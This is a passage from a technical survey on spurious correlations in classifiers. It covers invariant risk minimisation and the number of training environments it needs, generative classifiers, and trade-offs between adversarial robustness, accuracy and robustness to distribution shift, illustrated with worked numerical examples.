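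*Complexity Matters* (Qiu, Kuang and Goel, 2024) uses parities to vary the number of coordinates in the spurious feature. A parity multiplies several ±1 coordinates together, so changing any one of them reverses the result. When the input has m coordinates, each coordinate added to the parity weakens its initial learning signal by a factor of roughly √m. When the spurious parity had 4 coordinates, the core parity had 10 and the two agreed on 90% of examples, the network learned the spurious one first. According to the paper's theory, once the spurious parity is learned, the push towards the core parity falls to 36% of its normal strength, or to 4% if the two agree on 99% of examples.

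A parity over more dimensions is harder to learn because none of its coordinates is useful without all the others. By contrast, the cues in the running example add up, so more of them can make the combination faster to learn. In the ridge example, gradient descent from zero initially increases the spurious contribution k² times as fast as the core contribution. This ratio is 1 at D = 100. At D = 10,000, it is 100 in the first row of the table, about 1 in the second and third, and 0.01 in the fourth. Whether a low-dimensional feature is learned faster therefore depends on how its coordinates combine and on what stays fixed as their number changes.

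### Classifiers that model the whole input

The classifiers so far are discriminative, meaning they learn only to predict the label from the input. A generative classifier instead learns what inputs of each class look like and picks the class under which a new input is most probable. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) compare the two kinds in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, using artificial data much like those of Sagawa and colleagues. The core coordinate's noise has standard deviation σ, the single spurious coordinate has size B and matches the label 90% of the time, and all the other coordinates are pure noise.

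The generative method is linear discriminant analysis, which fits a Gaussian to each class, using the same covariance matrix for all classes. The discriminative method is logistic regression, which approaches the max-margin classifier. Using 32 examples in 1,024 dimensions, Li and colleagues varied B and the variance of the noise coordinates to map when each method did better.

| Region of the map | Better in distribution | Better out of distribution |
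|---|---|---|
| High noise variance | generative | generative |
| Low noise variance | discriminative | discriminative |
| Moderate noise variance and a large enough B | discriminative | generative |

Logistic regression can overfit the training examples more easily when the noise coordinates have more variance. A larger B makes it more likely to rely on the spurious coordinate. In the third region, the spurious coordinate is strong enough to give logistic regression good in-distribution accuracy, but the classifier fails on examples where that coordinate points to the wrong label.

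The total number of dimensions stays fixed throughout the maps. As with memorised minorities, how easily training can fit an example through its noise depends mostly on the squared length of the noise part, which is the number of noise coordinates times their variance. Doubling the number of noise coordinates should therefore have much the same effect as doubling their variance, and spreading the same total noise variance over more coordinates should change little.

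The generative method does well when the core feature is more consistent than the spurious one. For independent coordinates and unlimited data, linear discriminant analysis weights each coordinate by its average product with the label, divided by its variance within a class. A coordinate's average contribution is therefore its squared signal-to-noise ratio. For σ = 0.15, this contribution is 44 for the core coordinate and 1.8 for the spurious one at any B, so the method is right on nearly all minority examples. For σ = 0.6, the core coordinate's contribution falls to 2.8, and accuracy on the minority is about 63%. Li and colleagues also found that the generative method lost its advantage at σ = 0.6.

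This protection can fail when there are many spurious dimensions. If the 10,000 cues of the running example replace the single spurious coordinate, their combined contribution is 101, more than twice the core's 44. If the cues' edges then reverse, the generative classifier is almost always wrong. If the core coordinate were never noisy, as in the running example, the classifier would use only the core, given enough data.

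Li and colleagues trained generative and ordinary classifiers from scratch on five real image and text datasets, and the generative classifiers had better worst-group or out-of-distribution accuracy on all five. On Waterbirds, their worst-group accuracy was 79.4%, against 32.2% for ordinary training. Some of that gain came from a pre-trained image encoder, since a simpler encoder gave 61.7%. On a dataset of toxic comments, the generative classifier had higher worst-group accuracy than the ordinary one (61.4% against 53.3%) but lower in-distribution accuracy (79.8% against 90.6%), which matches the third region of the map.

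### When more dimensions help or hurt

The ridge example gives a general condition for cues that add up and have independent errors. If each coordinate's variance shrinks as 1/D^α and its squared edge as 1/D^β, then k² scales as D^(1 − α − β). As D increases, the classifier's reliance on the spurious feature keeps growing if α + β is below 1, levels off if the sum is exactly 1, and eventually falls towards zero if it is above 1. Correlated errors also limit the growth, because they cap the effective number of cues.

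The condition assumes a fixed ridge strength and plenty of data. With 1,000 training examples and no penalty, C is zero at D = 100, because the core coordinate explains every label and least squares puts weight only on it. At D = 10,000, choosing the smallest weights that fit the examples acts like a penalty. The formula for τ then gives a C of roughly 0.90 if each coordinate keeps its variance and edge. If only the total variance is fixed, C is still about 0.45, so spreading the feature makes it harmful when it was harmless before. C stays small, at about 0.008, only if the total evidence is fixed too.

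Dividing the variance helps because ridge regression and plain gradient descent favour high-variance directions, so a different optimiser can change the outcome. *How Does Preconditioning Guide Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks?* (2025) studies preconditioning, which rescales the steps that training takes in different directions. It argues that a preconditioning setting does more harm when the spurious feature lies in the directions it favours, whether those have high or low variance. An optimiser that favours low-variance directions could therefore make a thinly spread spurious feature easier to learn.

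## How many training environments are needed to identify the spurious dimensions

Ordinary training pools all its data and discards useful information about where each example came from. Cows might stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and 90% of those from another, while their shape stays the same. A method that is given each picture's environment (here, the country) can look for relations that hold equally in all environments. The number of environments it needs usually grows with the spurious dimension, usually written d_s. This need for more environments is a separate problem from the large margins a classifier can get by combining many cues, and it remains even with unlimited data from every environment.

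### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a training method, IRM. IRM splits the model into a representation Φ, which computes features from the input, and a classifier w, which predicts the label from those features. It minimises the total loss over the training environments, but requires the same w to be the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every environment.

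In the first example in "Invariant Risk Minimization", the task is to predict a number y from two inputs. The core input x₁ has variance σ², y equals x₁ plus noise of variance σ², and the spurious input x₂ equals y plus noise of variance 1. The two environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The best coefficient for predicting y from x₁ alone is 1 in both. From x₂ alone it is 0.952 in the first environment and 0.976 in the second, and the best coefficients for the two inputs together also differ. Only x₁ by itself therefore meets the condition that the best predictor be the same in every environment. ERM would give x₂ most of the weight because x₂ follows y more closely than x₁ does.

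The exact problem is hard to solve, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace the condition with a penalty. Writing R_e for the average loss in environment e, the practical version (IRMv1) minimises

Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ (dR_e(wΦ)/dw at w = 1)²],

where the sum runs over the environments and Φ now produces the prediction itself. The derivative is zero if scaling all the outputs up or down slightly would not reduce the loss in that environment. A predictor that is overconfident in one environment and underconfident in another therefore pays a penalty. The problem is still non-convex, so training can get stuck at a poor solution.

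### Two spurious dimensions

A small Gaussian example shows how a spurious feature can pass this test. The core feature has mean y and variance 1. Two spurious features also have variance 1, and their means are (2y, y) in environment A and (y, 2y) in environment B. For a feature with mean m·y and variance v, the best weight under logistic loss is 2m/v.

The best weight for the first spurious feature alone is 4 in A and 2 in B, so IRM excludes it, and it excludes the second for the same reason. But their sum has mean 3y and variance 2 in both environments, so its best weight is 3 in both. The sum alone classifies 98% of examples correctly, compared with 84% for the core feature. Combining the sum with the core feature raises accuracy to 99%, and IRM selects this combination because it has the lowest loss. If the spurious means in A reverse sign to (−2, −1), its accuracy falls to 7%.

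A third environment, C, with means (1, 1) shows that the sum is spurious, because its best weight changes to 2. No other combination of the two spurious features is stable either. With weights a and b, the means agree across all three environments only if 2a + b = a + 2b = a + b, which forces both weights to be zero. Adding the core feature doesn't help, since it contributes the same amount in every environment. The third environment does have to change the sum's mean, though. With means (0, 3), the sum would again have had a mean of 3y.

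With d_s spurious dimensions, a combination of spurious features has d_s weights to choose, and each training environment adds one linear equation that the weights must satisfy. If there are no more environments than spurious dimensions, some combination generally satisfies every equation and so looks stable.

### The linear theorem

In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) assume that the core and spurious features are Gaussian given the label, that the input is an invertible linear mixture of them, that the representation Φ is linear, and that each environment supplies unlimited data. Only the means and variances of the spurious features change between environments. If there are at most d_s environments, where d_s is the number of spurious dimensions, and their spurious means are linearly independent, some representation that uses spurious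 features meets IRM's condition and has a lower loss than the best core-only classifier, so IRM's best solution uses spurious features. If there are more than d_s environments, and the means and variances satisfy certain non-degeneracy conditions, no useful solution uses the spurious features.

When the spurious variance also changes, d_s + 1 environments can be one too few. Suppose the core feature has mean y and variance 1, and a single spurious feature has mean y and variance 1 in one environment but mean 2y and variance 3 in the other. The combination 2.414 × core + spurious has a best weight of 1 in both environments. It misclassifies about 10% of examples in the first and 7% in the second, against 16% for the core alone, so IRM would choose it even though there are more environments than spurious dimensions. The theorem's two non-degeneracy conditions exclude this case, but they can't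 both hold with exactly d_s + 1 environments. If all environments have the same spurious variance, d_s + 1 is enough by the argument used for A, B and C. If the variance changes independently of the means, d_s + 2 is enough. At d_s = 100, the one extra environment makes a negligible difference.

The assumption of linearly independent means matters much more. In the running example, all the edges change together. In a Gaussian version, every cue might have an edge of 0.1 in one environment and 0.2 in another. Any weighted combination of cues with the same mean in both environments must then have weights that add up to zero, so it carries no information about the label. Two environments are therefore enough in principle, even with 10,000 cues. The number of environments needed depends on how many independent ways the spurious relations can change, which can be far below the number of spurious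 coordinates.

When the relations do change independently, the surviving combination weakens gradually as environments accumulate. Suppose all spurious variances are 1 and every entry of the spurious means is an independent standard normal draw. The strongest stable combination of spurious features then has a signal-to-noise ratio of about

√((d_s − E + 1)/E),

where E is the number of environments. For d_s = 100 this gives:

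| Training environments | Signal-to-noise ratio of the best stable combination | Its accuracy in training |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.0 | nearly 100% |
| 10 | 3.0 | 99.9% |
| 25 | 1.7 | 96% |
| 50 | 1.0 | 84% |
| 75 | 0.6 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.1 | about 54% |
| 101 | none exists | – |

In a new environment drawn the same way, this combination has an even chance of pointing to the wrong label. Rosenfeld and colleagues also prove that, for balanced classes, the spurious combination alone does better than the core features wherever its signal-to-noise ratio is higher. If the core features have a ratio of 1, the spurious combination does better up to about 50 environments here. IRM can thus do a lot of harm when the number of environments is well below the threshold, but just below it there may be little spurious signal left to exploit.

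Arjovsky and colleagues gave an earlier guarantee for linear regression, which requires about d − r + d/r environments for d inputs and a representation of rank r (the number of independent features it keeps). With one core dimension and 100 spurious ones, that is about 201 environments. They thought the guarantee was pessimistic, since two environments were often enough in their experiments.

### Non-linear representations

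If Φ can be non-linear, extra environments may not rule out a bad solution. Rosenfeld and colleagues prove this by constructing such a solution. They draw a ball around the spurious mean of each label in each training environment. Their predictor uses only the core features inside these balls and all the features outside them, as ERM would.

High dimension makes this predictor hard to detect. Gaussian examples with unit variance lie at a distance of about √d_s from their mean, and almost none lie much further away. If the balls have radius √(εd_s) for some ε above 1, they miss at most a fraction

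exp(−d_s min(ε − 1, (ε − 1)²)/8)

of the training data. For d_s = 100 and ε = 2, that is about four examples in a million. On all the others the predictor is identical to the ideal core-only classifier, and its IRM penalty is roughly proportional to the square of this tiny fraction.

If a test environment's spurious mean is far from all the training means, nearly every example falls outside the balls, where the predictor behaves like ERM. Its error can then exceed 97%. An error this high requires that ERM's spurious weights work reasonably well in each training environment and that the test mean be a large enough negative combination of the training means.

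The distance requirement is strict. With d_s = 100 and ε = 2, the test mean must be more than 14 noise standard deviations from every training mean for either label. Simply reversing one training environment doesn't meet this requirement, because examples of one label then land in the other label's ball, where the predictor uses the core. The theorem proves that a bad near-solution exists but doesn't establish that gradient descent finds it. The result does rule out any general guarantee for non-linear IRM based on the number of environments.

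### Spurious features that make no mistakes

IRM has a further weakness in classification, where a predictor can be right every time in every training environment even though the relation between the feature it uses and the label changes. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives an example with one spurious feature, equal to y in the first environment, y/2 in the second and −y at test time. The feature's sign predicts every training label correctly, so no classifier has a lower error rate in either environment, but it predicts every test label incorrectly.

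They prove that IRM fails if the spurious features linearly separate the two labels across all the training environments and carry less information than the core features. They add that separation is likely with fewer than d_s/2 environments. If the spurious features for each label stay close to one point in each environment, E environments produce 2E points, and a hyperplane in d_s dimensions can separate up to d_s randomly placed points however they are labelled. With d_s = 100, fewer than 50 environments would therefore leave the labels separable. Somewhat more environments may still leave them separable, because random points often remain separable until there are about twice as many of them as dimensions.

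In the running example, more environments might not help at all. At D = 10,000, the equal vote makes essentially no mistakes on 1,000 examples, whether p is 0.55 or 0.60. With unlimited data, logistic loss could reveal that the best level of confidence in the vote differs between the two environments. But on a finite training set without mistakes, larger weights reduce the loss in both environments and shrink IRM's penalty towards zero, so two environments that are sufficient in theory can fail to identify the spurious dimensions in practice.

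Deng and Jia's own method replaces environments with human labels. It first learns the least informative feature that predicts well, then changes that feature drastically in an example, and a person judges whether the label has changed. If it hasn't, the method removes the feature and starts again. They prove that this can work with a single environment when the features are linear. On coloured digits where the relation between colour and label was reversed at test time, the method reached 60.0% accuracy, compared with 20.4% for IRM and 9.9% for ERM.

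### Methods that need fewer environments

IRM searches only for a classifier that is optimal in every training environment. Other methods use additional information in the data from these environments to find the spurious directions directly.

*Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) starts from the average input for one label in each environment. In the example, the average cow (y = +1) is (1, 2, 1) in environment A, (1, 1, 2) in B and (1, 1, 1) in C, where the first entry is the core feature. The core entry is the same in all three, so the averages differ only in the spurious directions. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the averages vary, and ordinary training on the remaining directions then gives the best core-only classifier. This version, ISR-Mean, needs d_s + 1 environments to identify all d_s spurious dimensions,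 because E averages give at most E − 1 independent differences. It avoids IRM's non-convex search and makes no assumption about the variances.

Having more classes can reduce the number of environments needed. With k classes, each class supplies its own E − 1 differences, so ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 environments are enough if the differences from different classes are independent. If two classes have opposite means, as cows and camels do, the second class doesn't reduce the number, because its differences are those of the first with the sign reversed.

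A third version, ISR-Cov, compares covariance matrices and needs only two environments. If the variance of every spurious direction changes by the same amount and the core variance stays fixed, the difference between the two matrices reveals all the spurious directions at once.

These counts assume unlimited data, and having limited data makes a large difference in the running example. With two environments at p = 0.55 and p = 0.60 and 1,000 examples in each, half of them cows, the true difference between the average cows has length 10, but sampling error adds a random vector of length about 6. Removing the estimated direction lowers the vote's signal-to-noise ratio at p = 0.55 from 10 to 5.3, which is still enough to classify practically every training example correctly.

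*Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) presents an algorithm for which the required number of environments grows only with the logarithm of d_s, the number of spurious dimensions. The paper assumes that each environment's spurious covariance matrix contains a random component, GGᵀ, where the entries of G are independent standard normal draws. In each round, the algorithm takes a new group of environments and keeps the largest set of directions whose covariance, given the label, matches across that group. Core directions always match, while spurious ones match only by chance and are unlikely to do so again in the next group, so each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions.

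At d_s = 100, about seven halvings are enough. The theorem leaves out constants and further logarithmic factors, so it doesn't give an exact number of environments per round. Under the same random covariances, Chen and colleagues prove that IRM with up to d_s environments can still accept a purely spurious feature. They mention a simpler algorithm that needs only a constant number of environments, but call it extremely brittle.

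Limiting how many features a classifier may use can also reduce the number of environments needed. A combination of 10 spurious features has 10 weights, so in general it can't satisfy the equations from 11 environments, even if there are 100 spurious features to choose from. Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization (Zhou et al., 2022) applies this idea by adding a sparsity constraint to IRM throughout training. The counting argument assumes that core and spurious features are in separate input variables. If every variable mixes them, as pixels may, limiting the number of variables doesn't limit the number of spurious dimensions.

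| Method at d_s = 100 | Environments required | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| IRM, linear | 101, or 102 if the spurious variance also changes | The search finds the best solution |
| ISR-Mean | 101 | No redundant spurious means |
| ISR with 10 classes | 11 | Independent changes in each class |
| IRM limited to 10 features | 11 | Separate core and spurious inputs, equal variances |
| Iterative feature matching | About seven rounds with several environments each | Random spurious covariances |
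| ISR-Cov | 2 | Spurious variance changes, core variance doesn't |

The results that require fewer environments rely on stronger assumptions about how the environments differ. For example, ISR-Cov would identify no spurious dimensions from environments A, B and C, because their variances are all the same.

### Experiments with more spurious dimensions

Rosenfeld and colleagues tested their threshold on artificial data with three core and six spurious dimensions. In distribution, the core features allowed 71.9% accuracy and the spurious features allowed nearly 100%. With up to six environments, IRM generally did about as badly as ERM when the spurious means were reversed. With seven or more, it came close to the best classifier that uses only core features. IRM occasionally succeeded with six, perhaps because the bad solution is then a single point that training can miss. Without careful tuning,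 IRM often collapsed to the ERM solution.

In *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery*, Aubin, Słowik and colleagues (2021) added spurious dimensions to six small problems while holding fixed the number of environments at three and core dimensions at five. Three of the problems were copies of the other three, with the core and spurious features mixed by a random rotation. At test time, they shuffled the spurious features between examples.

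In the problem closest to Rosenfeld and colleagues' model, each environment has its own random mean for every spurious feature. Adding spurious dimensions made every algorithm perform worse, as the theory predicts. With five spurious dimensions and three environments, IRM's error was 48% to 49%, no better than guessing. In a separate test that kept five spurious dimensions and added environments, IRM approached the best possible error at about six environments. An artificial version of the cow and camel problem also became harder as spurious dimensions were added, at least until there were as many of them as core dimensions.

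IRM's performance did not suffer in the regression problem, however, with or without the rotation. In this problem, the spurious features are effects of y, as in Arjovsky and colleagues' first example, and the environments differ only in the noise level σ². A likely explanation is that all the spurious features change with this one number, so adding more of them increases the number of dimensions but not the number of independent ways they can vary across environments. IGA, a method that tries to equalise the gradients from different environments, failed on the same problem with just one spurious feature.

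The algorithms may have failed these tests partly because Aubin and colleagues chose their settings by validation error in the training environments, which tends to favour reliance on spurious features, as it did with the ridge penalty. On the same classification problems, with five spurious dimensions, Wang and colleagues found that ISR-Mean matched the ideal classifier once there were more than five environments, while IRM needed more. ISR-Cov needed only two environments on versions where the spurious variance changed. Chen and colleagues used 32 spurious dimensions and at most 15 environments, and their algorithm was more accurate than IRM and ERM were with the same number.

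Real datasets rarely have dozens of environments, but a few can still help. Wang and colleagues applied their methods, ISR-Mean and ISR-Cov, to the last hidden layer of trained networks, treating water and land backgrounds in Waterbirds as two environments. ISR-Mean raised an ordinary network's worst-group accuracy from 62.9% to 76.1%, and ISR-Cov raised it to 82.5%. With two environments, the averages for one label differ in only one direction, so ISR-Mean's improvement may mean that much of the network's reliance on the background lies close to a single direction.

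In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) found similar evidence with text. They trained linear classifiers on 768 numbers that a fixed language model computed for each text. They tested three datasets with three ways of creating a spurious relation, and each of the nine cases had two training environments in which the relation differed in strength. When the relation reversed at test time, IRM beat ERM in all nine cases, by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but it did 2.2 to 11.7 points worse in distribution. This doesn't contradict the linear theorem, because each case had essentially one shortcut whose strength varied, even though the representation had 768 dimensions.

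The result also held for a correlation that the researchers had not inserted. Gender predicted profession in 99% of the biographies in one environment and 80% in the other. After this correlation was reversed, average accuracy over ten pairs of professions was 78.8% for IRM and 43.4% for ERM. Actors' names were harder because the language model had already learned associations with them. A moderate penalty raised accuracy from 73.9% to 74.5%, while a penalty ten times as strong made the classifier much less sensitive to the names but lowered accuracy to 70.4%.

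## Trade-offs between accuracy, adversarial robustness and robustness to shift

Standard accuracy is a classifier's in-distribution accuracy. Robust accuracy is the share of in-distribution examples that the classifier still gets right when an adversary makes the most damaging change of size at most ε to each input. Accuracy under shift is the classifier's accuracy after the relation between the spurious features and the label has changed. An adversary chooses each change to fool a particular classifier, whereas a shift changes the whole distribution and isn't aimed at any classifier.

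The adversary can change the input by at most ε, measured in a chosen norm. An L∞ adversary can change every coordinate by up to ε. An L2 adversary can move the input a Euclidean distance of up to ε, and an L1 adversary can make changes whose absolute sizes add up to at most ε. The usual defence is adversarial training, which repeatedly finds the most damaging changes for the current weights and lowers the loss on the altered examples.

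### One strong feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) analyses a problem much like the running example. One strong feature equals the label y with probability p, for instance 0.95, and −y otherwise. Here p describes the strong feature, not the spurious coordinates. There are also d weak features, each Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small.

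The equal-weight average of the d weak features has the correct sign with probability Φ(η√d), because its signal-to-noise ratio grows as √d. If η stays fixed, this probability approaches 100% as d grows. If η = 3/√d, it is 99.87% at any d. At d = 10,000, η is then 0.03, and a single weak feature has the correct sign only 51.2% of the time.

An L∞ adversary with a budget of 2η can shift every weak feature by 2η against the label. This moves each mean from ηy to −ηy, and the average of the weak features then predicts the label correctly only 0.13% of the time. If η = 3/√d, the budget is 6/√d, which is 0.6 at d = 100 and 0.06 at d = 10,000. The same evidence is therefore easier for this adversary to reverse when it is spread over more dimensions. Neither budget is large enough to change the sign of the strong feature, which is 1 or −1.

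### The limit on robust accuracy

Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier with a standard accuracy of at least 1 − δ has a robust accuracy of at most

δp/(1 − p)

against an L∞ adversary with a budget of at least 2η. For p = 0.95 this is 19δ. A classifier with 99% standard accuracy can then have at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% at most 76%. Using the strong feature alone gives 95% on both.

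In the proof, an adversary reverses the weak features of a cow whose strong feature correctly indicates a cow. The altered cow then looks exactly like an unaltered camel whose strong feature wrongly indicates a cow. The classifier must give both the same answer, so it is right about one and wrong about the other.

Let e be the classifier's error rate on unaltered examples with a wrong strong feature, and e′ its error rate on those with a right one. Its standard error is (1 − p)e + pe′. After the attack, its accuracy is pe + (1 − p)e′, because each altered example has the same features as an unaltered example with the opposite label, and the classifier gets one right exactly when it gets the other wrong. When p is at least 1/2, the accuracy after the attack is at most p/(1 − p) times the standard error, which gives the theorem.

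If the weak features reverse at test time, the inputs have the same distribution as after this attack, so the same bound limits accuracy under shift. In this model, resisting either the adversary or the shift requires ignoring the weak features, which lowers standard accuracy. More training data doesn't help, since the theorem already assumes full knowledge of the distribution.

The conflict arises only when the strong feature is imperfect. At p = 1, no camel has a cow's strong feature, so a classifier loses no accuracy by relying entirely on that feature. The bound is then infinite and restricts nothing. The running example also has a perfect strong feature, and its core-only classifier withstands any L∞ attack with a budget below 1.

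Ordinary training can still produce a classifier with little adversarial robustness. The max-margin classifier in the running example relies mostly on the spurious block, so an L∞ budget of 0.2, twice the edge, is enough to make it wrong on almost every new example. Tsipras and colleagues prove a similar result for their own model, with η at least 4/√d and p at most 0.975. A soft-margin support vector machine gets above 99% standard accuracy but below 1% robust accuracy. Adversarial training gives the weak features no weight, and both accuracies equal p.

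### The cost on real pictures

Tsipras and colleagues trained linear classifiers to distinguish handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding less correlated pixels raised standard accuracy but lowered robustness. This supports their explanation, at least for linear classifiers.

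In the same study, an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, scored 92.20% on unaltered pictures and 0.00% when an adversary could change each colour value by up to 8/255. Adversarial training lowered the first score to 79.57% and raised the second to 41.93%. With very small training sets, however, adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy on unaltered pictures, especially for handwritten digits.

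Later networks have reduced this loss of accuracy but not eliminated it. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 published robust models with ordinary ones. On CIFAR-10 with the same budget, the robust models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on unaltered pictures than ordinary networks of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the gap was 17.5 points. The most robust CIFAR-10 model scored 93.6% on unaltered pictures and 75.28% under attack, while the best ordinary model scored 99.5% on unaltered pictures.

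Adversarial robustness can reduce accuracy on rare classes more than it reduces average accuracy. *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies a version of the Tsipras model in which every feature is Gaussian. In one example, four strong features have mean 1, 48 weak features have mean 0.5, and the L∞ budget is 0.75. When the two classes are equally common, the best standard classifier misclassifies about 0.003% of unaltered examples and the best robust classifier misclassifies 2.3%. When one class is about seven times as common as the other, the best robust classifier misclassifies half of the rare class.

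### Why adversarial training can increase reliance on spurious features

*Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi, 2022) shows that adversarial training can make a model more vulnerable to distribution shifts, whereas the Tsipras model suggests that it should protect against them. The paper uses linear regression with Gaussian inputs. The target is a weighted sum of the core features plus noise, and the spurious features correlate with the core features but add no further information about the target.

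For a model with weights θ, let σ be its root-mean-square error on unaltered data. On any example, the adversary can raise the absolute error by exactly ε‖θ‖, and for Gaussian data the average absolute error is √(2/π) σ. The average squared error under attack is therefore

(1 − 2/π)σ² + (√(2/π) σ + ε‖θ‖)².

The norm of θ in this formula is the dual of the adversary's norm. It is the ordinary length of θ for an L2 adversary, the largest absolute weight for an L1 adversary, and the sum of absolute weights for an L∞ adversary. Adversarial training thus acts like a penalty on the weights, similar to the one in ridge regression, where a moderate penalty also increased reliance on spurious features.

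A simple example shows why the adversary's norm matters. Suppose the target equals a single core feature, and one spurious feature is identical to it in training. A linear model then fits the training data perfectly whenever its weights on the two features add up to 1. If the model uses only the core feature, an adversary with budget ε can raise the error by ε under any of the L1, L2 and L∞ norms. Splitting the weight equally reduces this to 0.71ε for an L2 adversary and 0.5ε for an L1 adversary, which must divide their budgets to change both features. An L∞ adversary can still raise the error by ε, because it can change each feature by the full ε.

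The scale of the spurious feature changes this last result. If the spurious feature is ten times as large as the core feature, a weight of 0.1 on it fits the data, and the L∞ adversary can raise the error by only 0.1ε. L∞ training then favours the spurious feature too. In simulations by Moayeri and colleagues with two core and three spurious features, larger L1 and L2 budgets moved weight to the spurious features, while L∞ budgets did so only when those features had a larger scale than the core ones. When the spurious correlations changed, performance also fell more for models that used all the features than for core-only models.

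Reliance on spurious features also grows with their number. With c core features among m in total, Moayeri and colleagues found that the spurious share of the squared weights levelled off at (m − c)/m for large L1 budgets. For four core features, this is 20% with one spurious feature and 80% with sixteen. The share reflects equal weights on every feature, so adding copies of one spurious feature would raise it even though they provide no independent evidence.

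Both effects appear in the running example. The table gives the accuracy of two linear classifiers at D = 10,000.

| Classifier | Ordinary data | L∞ attack, budget 0.2 | L2 attack, budget 2 | Edges reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Core coordinate alone | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Equal vote | nearly 100% | nearly 0% | nearly 100% | nearly 0% |

An L2 adversary can defeat the core-only classifier by changing one coordinate from 1 to −1, but to defeat the vote it would have to move a typical example a distance of about 10. If the weights have unit length, the strongest L2 attack of a given size lowers label times output by the same amount for every example and every choice of weights. The max-margin classifier is therefore already the linear classifier that withstands the largest L2 attack on the training set, and L2 adversarial training would still favour the vote.

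An L∞ adversary instead lowers the product of label and output by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. A budget of ε = 0.25 exceeds every spurious coordinate's average agreement with the label in the training set, so any weight on the spurious block lowers the average margin under attack, and the best classifier uses only the core. But at a budget of 0.05, the spurious block would keep a margin of at least about 5, compared with 0.95 for the core. L∞ training therefore helps here only if the budget is large enough to cancel the spurious cues.

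The results of Tsipras and colleagues and of Moayeri and colleagues are therefore compatible. Adversarial training discards features that the adversary can reverse with a small perturbation and keeps those that require a large one. An L∞ adversary can reverse a faint pattern spread over thousands of pixels by changing each pixel slightly. A green meadow behind a cow is hard for any adversary with a small budget to reverse, even though moving the cow to a beach removes the meadow completely.

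### Experiments with backgrounds

Moayeri and colleagues tested 20 existing networks adversarially trained on ImageNet, covering two architectures, two norms and five perturbation budgets. One test used ImageNet-9, whose images show objects pasted onto backgrounds from the same class or a random class. The more a network relies on the background, the more its accuracy drops when same-class backgrounds are replaced with random ones. This drop was larger than in ordinary networks for nine of the ten L2-trained networks and five of the ten L∞-trained ones. For a ResNet-50 trained with the largest L2 budget, random backgrounds reduced accuracy by 18.9% of its original value, compared with 9.7% for the ordinary ResNet-50.

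On Waterbirds, they retrained only the last layer of each network. All ten L2-trained networks and six of the ten L∞-trained ones had a larger accuracy gap between birds on usual and unusual backgrounds than ordinary networks did. The stronger effect of L2 training matches the theory.

The robust networks were also worse at recognising objects in general, which complicates the comparison. The ResNet-50 with the largest L2 budget had an ImageNet accuracy of 56.13%, against 75.80% for the ordinary one. A network that is worse at detecting shapes may depend more on the background even if it has learned nothing new about backgrounds. Moayeri and colleagues partly address this by comparing the networks on two other test sets. On pictures with added noise or blur, which affect object and background alike, accuracy was roughly proportional to ImageNet accuracy across the networks. On pictures of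 household objects in unusual places and positions, the robust networks did worse than their ImageNet accuracy would predict.

They also increased one colour channel by 0.25 in CIFAR-10 images, choosing a channel that usually corresponded to the label. A stronger correlation made ordinarily trained networks more accurate under attack, provided it also held in the test images. This is expected when a spurious feature is too large for the adversary to reverse.

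### When small perturbations improve robustness to shift

*On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (Wang, Pan and Wang, 2026) identifies conditions under which adversarial training improves robustness to shift instead of reducing it. The paper's model has one core feature and one spurious feature, both Gaussian. The core feature's mean always has the same sign as the label. The spurious feature's mean has the same sign as the label with probability ζ, which is 1/2 at test time. A feature's separability is the distance between its two clusters relative to their spread.

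Full adversarial training is hard to analyse because the perturbations change at every step, so Wang and colleagues analyse a two-stage version. They train a linear classifier on clean data, perturb every training example once against that classifier, and train a second classifier on the perturbed data. They then ask whether the second classifier does better than the first on the balanced test data.

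When ζ is high and the spurious feature is more separable than the core feature, both L2 and L∞ perturbations can reduce accuracy. L∞ perturbations can increase accuracy when ζ is high and the core feature is the more separable one, or when ζ is moderate, over a wide range of separabilities. L2 perturbations gave no consistent improvement.

A likely explanation is that an L∞ perturbation subtracts the same amount from every feature, so the feature with the weaker average signal loses a larger share of it. If both features have means of size 1 and ζ = 0.75, the spurious feature's average signal is 0.5, and a perturbation of 0.1 removes 10% of the core signal and 20% of the spurious one. If the spurious means instead have size 3 and ζ = 0.95, the spurious feature's average signal is 2.7, and the core feature loses the larger share. In the running example, the core signal is 1 and each spurious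 signal is 0.1, which is why a large enough L∞ budget favours the core feature.

This may also explain why L∞ training reduced some networks' reliance on backgrounds, a result that Moayeri and colleagues could not account for. But the evidence for the reversal comes from linear classifiers on two-dimensional artificial data, and the theoretical maps use a perturbation of only 0.01. Wang and colleagues found the same pattern when they recomputed the perturbations at every training step, but they didn't test real images, where separability is hard to measure, or vary the number of spurious dimensions.

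### When removing a spurious feature lowers accuracy

Another way to protect against shift is to delete the spurious feature from the data. This lowers accuracy if the core features predict the label imperfectly, as in the Tsipras model. Khani and Liang (2020) prove in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that deletion can lower accuracy even when the core features determine the label exactly.

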